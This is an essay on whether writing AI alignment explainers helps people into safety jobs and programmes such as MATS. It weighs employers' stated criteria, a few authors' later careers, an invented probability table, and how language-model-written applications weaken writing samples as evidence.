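The beginners' video series on the same theory also had outside support. Its makers produced it during a 2022 summer research fellowship, with Diffractor as their mentor. Few people would do the work involved for karma alone. The makers together spent about 400 hours learning the theory and another 320 writing, filming and editing, and the series eventually received 140 karma, or roughly one point for every five hours.

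### What employers look for

Jobs in alignment research mostly call for research or engineering experience. For one job, Anthropic wants "some experience contributing to empirical AI research projects" and says strong candidates may have written machine-learning papers. The person hired would also contribute to papers, blog posts and talks, so it would help to be able to explain results, mainly the team's own.

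Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, which Rohin Shah leads, said in 2026 that it especially wanted people who share its mission, take initiative and work well with others. Applicants don't have to be experienced researchers, because some roles depend more on engineering. The team asks for a short note in "simple blunt language" and warns that the reader dislikes jargon. The team also struggles to tell from a CV whether someone cares about extreme risks from AI. A good explanatory post might help show that they do, especially if their previous jobs had nothing to do with AI safety.

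METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relies more on tests. Its *Careers* page lists a code screen, paid take-home tasks, interviews and a paid work trial of about two days, but not publications or writing samples. An explainer might help someone prepare for these tests, but it wouldn't replace any of them.

Some employers pay specifically for explanation. The research nonprofit FAR AI's *Technical Communications Specialist (Expression of Interest)* sought people with skills ranging from technical writing to graphic design and social media. The job was to communicate FAR AI's own findings, which makes it closer to adjunct distillation than to independent work. *Rational Animations is looking for an AI safety scriptwriter* offered $50 to $150 an hour for video scripts, though anyone on the top rate could work only ten hours a week at first. The channel had just one person writing about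 AI safety and wanted to publish many more explainers.

These two jobs show that people can earn money by explaining alignment, but they don't show that it's a common career. Both require skills that a LessWrong post may not demonstrate, such as design or writing for video.

There is much less public evidence about grants. LessWrong lists two distillation fellowships that the website AISafety.info announced in 2023, the second lasting three months. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, offers grants that support people while they study, explore the field and look for work, and recipients could presumably write explainers during that time. We can't tell from this whether a grant-maker would prefer a good explainer to a modest original result.

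### Getting into a training programme

Many newcomers try to enter the field through MATS, formerly called SERI MATS. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced places for 120 fellows, who would work with mentors or with groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team and Redwood Research. About 2,200 people applied (MATS, 2026), so roughly one in 18 received an offer.

A language model graded the first stage of applications, so forum recognition could help there only if the applicant mentioned it and the model gave it some weight. A human reviewer might also have remembered enjoying a popular post.

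MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* gives a formula for scoring applicants interested in experimental research. Research skills make up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and a third component the remaining 15%. The technical part consists of machine-learning engineering (17.5% of the total score), software engineering (10.5%) and mathematics (7%).

MATS also multiplies the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matches the research they want to do. An applicant with a research score of 6 and directly relevant experience therefore gets the same result on that component as one with a score of 10 and only distantly related experience. If MATS counts explainers as research experience at all, one about a mentor's research area would probably help more than an equally good one about something else.

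Later stages give a good explainer more chances to show what they can do. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes having about a week to take standardised tests, provide references and write essays for the autumn 2026 programme. A researcher who had checked drafts of an applicant's explainer might be able to provide one of those references. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether a test of "research taste" predicts which applicants mentors will choose. Taste here mostly means recognising promising questions, and a distiller who works only on questions other people chose gets less practice at it.

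*Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* describes a selection task that requires both research and explanation. Applicants for the 2025 round had about 12 hours, and at most 20, to investigate a problem in interpretability. They then submitted a write-up, with up to two extra hours for a summary. Nanda told them, "I value communication skill, don't rush the write up!" Practice at writing explainers would help with the write-up, but applicants still had to do some research of their own.

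Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, looked for qualities closer to those a synthesis demonstrates. It received more than 700 applications for its first session in 2026. Jacob reports in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the organisers interviewed nearly everyone who described the field's priorities clearly. Most of the unsuccessful applicants whose problems seemed fixable hadn't absorbed those priorities. Jacob guessed that people learn them by reading many different sources, which writing a field overview also requires. The organisers also rated people higher if they explained step by step how a risk might lead to harm.

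None of these criteria include karma, curation or the Annual Review. Recognition on the forums may still help indirectly, because more people who might hire the author see the post. A high score probably matters less than being read by the right person. The summary of a report on biological threats, for example, was unpopular but reached the right person.

### What some explainers did next

The later careers of a few explainers are at least consistent with Wentworth's advice.

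Mark Xu published "The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" in October 2020 and "Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?" that November. As of May 2026, the posts had 181 and 96 karma, respectively. In 2021, Xu went from explaining Christiano's ideas to co-writing the report on eliciting latent knowledge with him.

**Callum McDougall** helped lead the 2022 distillation practicum and published the illustrated explainer of induction heads in January 2023. By July 2024, McDougall was writing about how ARENA, a technical AI safety bootcamp, makes its course materials. Of the four, McDougall came closest to a continuing career in explanation.

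**Rohin Shah**, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, now leads the DeepMind team described above. Shah did a lot of original research in between, so the newsletter is only one possible reason Shah got that role.

**Zoe Williams** stopped writing the weekly forum summaries to take a management job at Rethink Priorities, which had supported the summaries. The employer had definitely seen this explanatory work, but Williams may also have impressed it in other ways.

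These four are easy to find because they succeeded. Many people who wrote an explainer and never got a job in the field will be hard to find, so the examples can't show how often explainers lead to work. The people who write explainers may also be those who would have done well anyway.

Three of the four moved on to research or management. If that is typical, rewarding explainers with jobs could worsen the shortage of experienced explainers, because the best ones would keep leaving for other work.

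### How much an explainer reveals

An employer could see a good explainer as evidence that its author understands difficult material and writes clearly. But it doesn't show whether the author can find a worthwhile question or make progress when nobody knows the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 applicants would make strong researchers. Six of those 10 and 27 of the other 90 have written a good explainer. Only three of the strong applicants and three of the others have a good original result.

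| What the employer sees | Strong applicants | Others | Chance that the applicant is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| A good explainer | 6 | 27 | 18% |
| A good original result | 3 | 3 | 50% |

In this example, an explainer nearly doubles the probability that an applicant is a strong researcher, while an original result multiplies it by five. A research employer with no prejudice against explanation would therefore be right to value the original result more. Writing an explainer could still be a sensible choice for the applicant, because far fewer people manage to produce a good original result.

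The comparison would differ for a communications job like the one at FAR AI, because the employer would mainly want to know whether the applicant can explain things, and a good explanatory post is the best evidence of that. The job Demski advertised falls in between, because it required advanced mathematics but no new theorems.

A post that explains a theory and then finds a mistake in it, or tests one of its predictions, may be the strongest sample because it shows skill in both exposition and research. The criteria at MATS and Anthropic give research more weight than exposition, so the original research probably counts for more in an application for a research job, even if it takes up only a few paragraphs.

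### After language models

It used to be harder to write well about a subject without understanding it. If all 100 applicants in the invented example could use a language model to produce equally good explainers, the employer would learn nothing about an applicant from seeing one, and the chance that its author was strong would go back to 10%.

Something similar has happened to cover letters on the jobs site Freelancer.com. Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It's making companies — and job seekers — miserable* describes a study by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert of tens of thousands of applications. After ChatGPT came out, the letters became longer and better written, but employers relied on them less, and the hiring rate and average starting wage both fell. A cover letter is easier to fake than an explanation of hard mathematics, but models have become much better at explaining mathematics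 too.

Recruiters in AI safety have noticed the change. Lateral Workshop discouraged applications written by language models but didn't ban them, and those applications "consistently underperformed". Jacob thought AI text helped weak applications slightly, but not enough to matter, and made good ones sound more like everyone else's. Another recruiter, in a LessWrong discussion, regretted letting candidates use models for their written answers. Most had polished them with Claude, so it gave no one an advantage.

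One participant in that discussion replied that recruiters should now ignore style and judge content. This could hurt people who write explainers, because much of their content comes from someone else. They would have to rely on accuracy, well-chosen examples and perhaps some criticism of their own.

Some organisations have tried to keep AI out of writing samples or to detect it. In February 2025, Anthropic's application form asked people not to use AI assistants, partly so that the company could judge their "non-AI-assisted communication skills" (Willison, 2025). Anthropic now links applicants to a separate policy on using AI. MATS ran its summer 2026 applications through an AI-text detector and examined whether applicants with AI-written answers scored lower (MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*).

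Code samples have the same problem. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Tom MacWright, who wrote that an application "tells me nothing about this person" when the résumé, portfolio website and projects all appear to be the work of a model. DeepMind's alignment team has accepted AI help with code, and it lets applicants use coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most who choose not to use them to fail. So an applicant may need to show skill with AI in one part of an application and write without it in another.

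Language models make it harder to judge someone by a finished explainer, whether or not it follows LessWrong's rules on labelling AI text. Employers can learn more by reading the author's answers to readers' questions or asking for a new example in an interview. Explainers from before ChatGPT, like Xu's, are still fairly good evidence that their authors could write and understood the subject, but people entering the field now can't offer such a sample.
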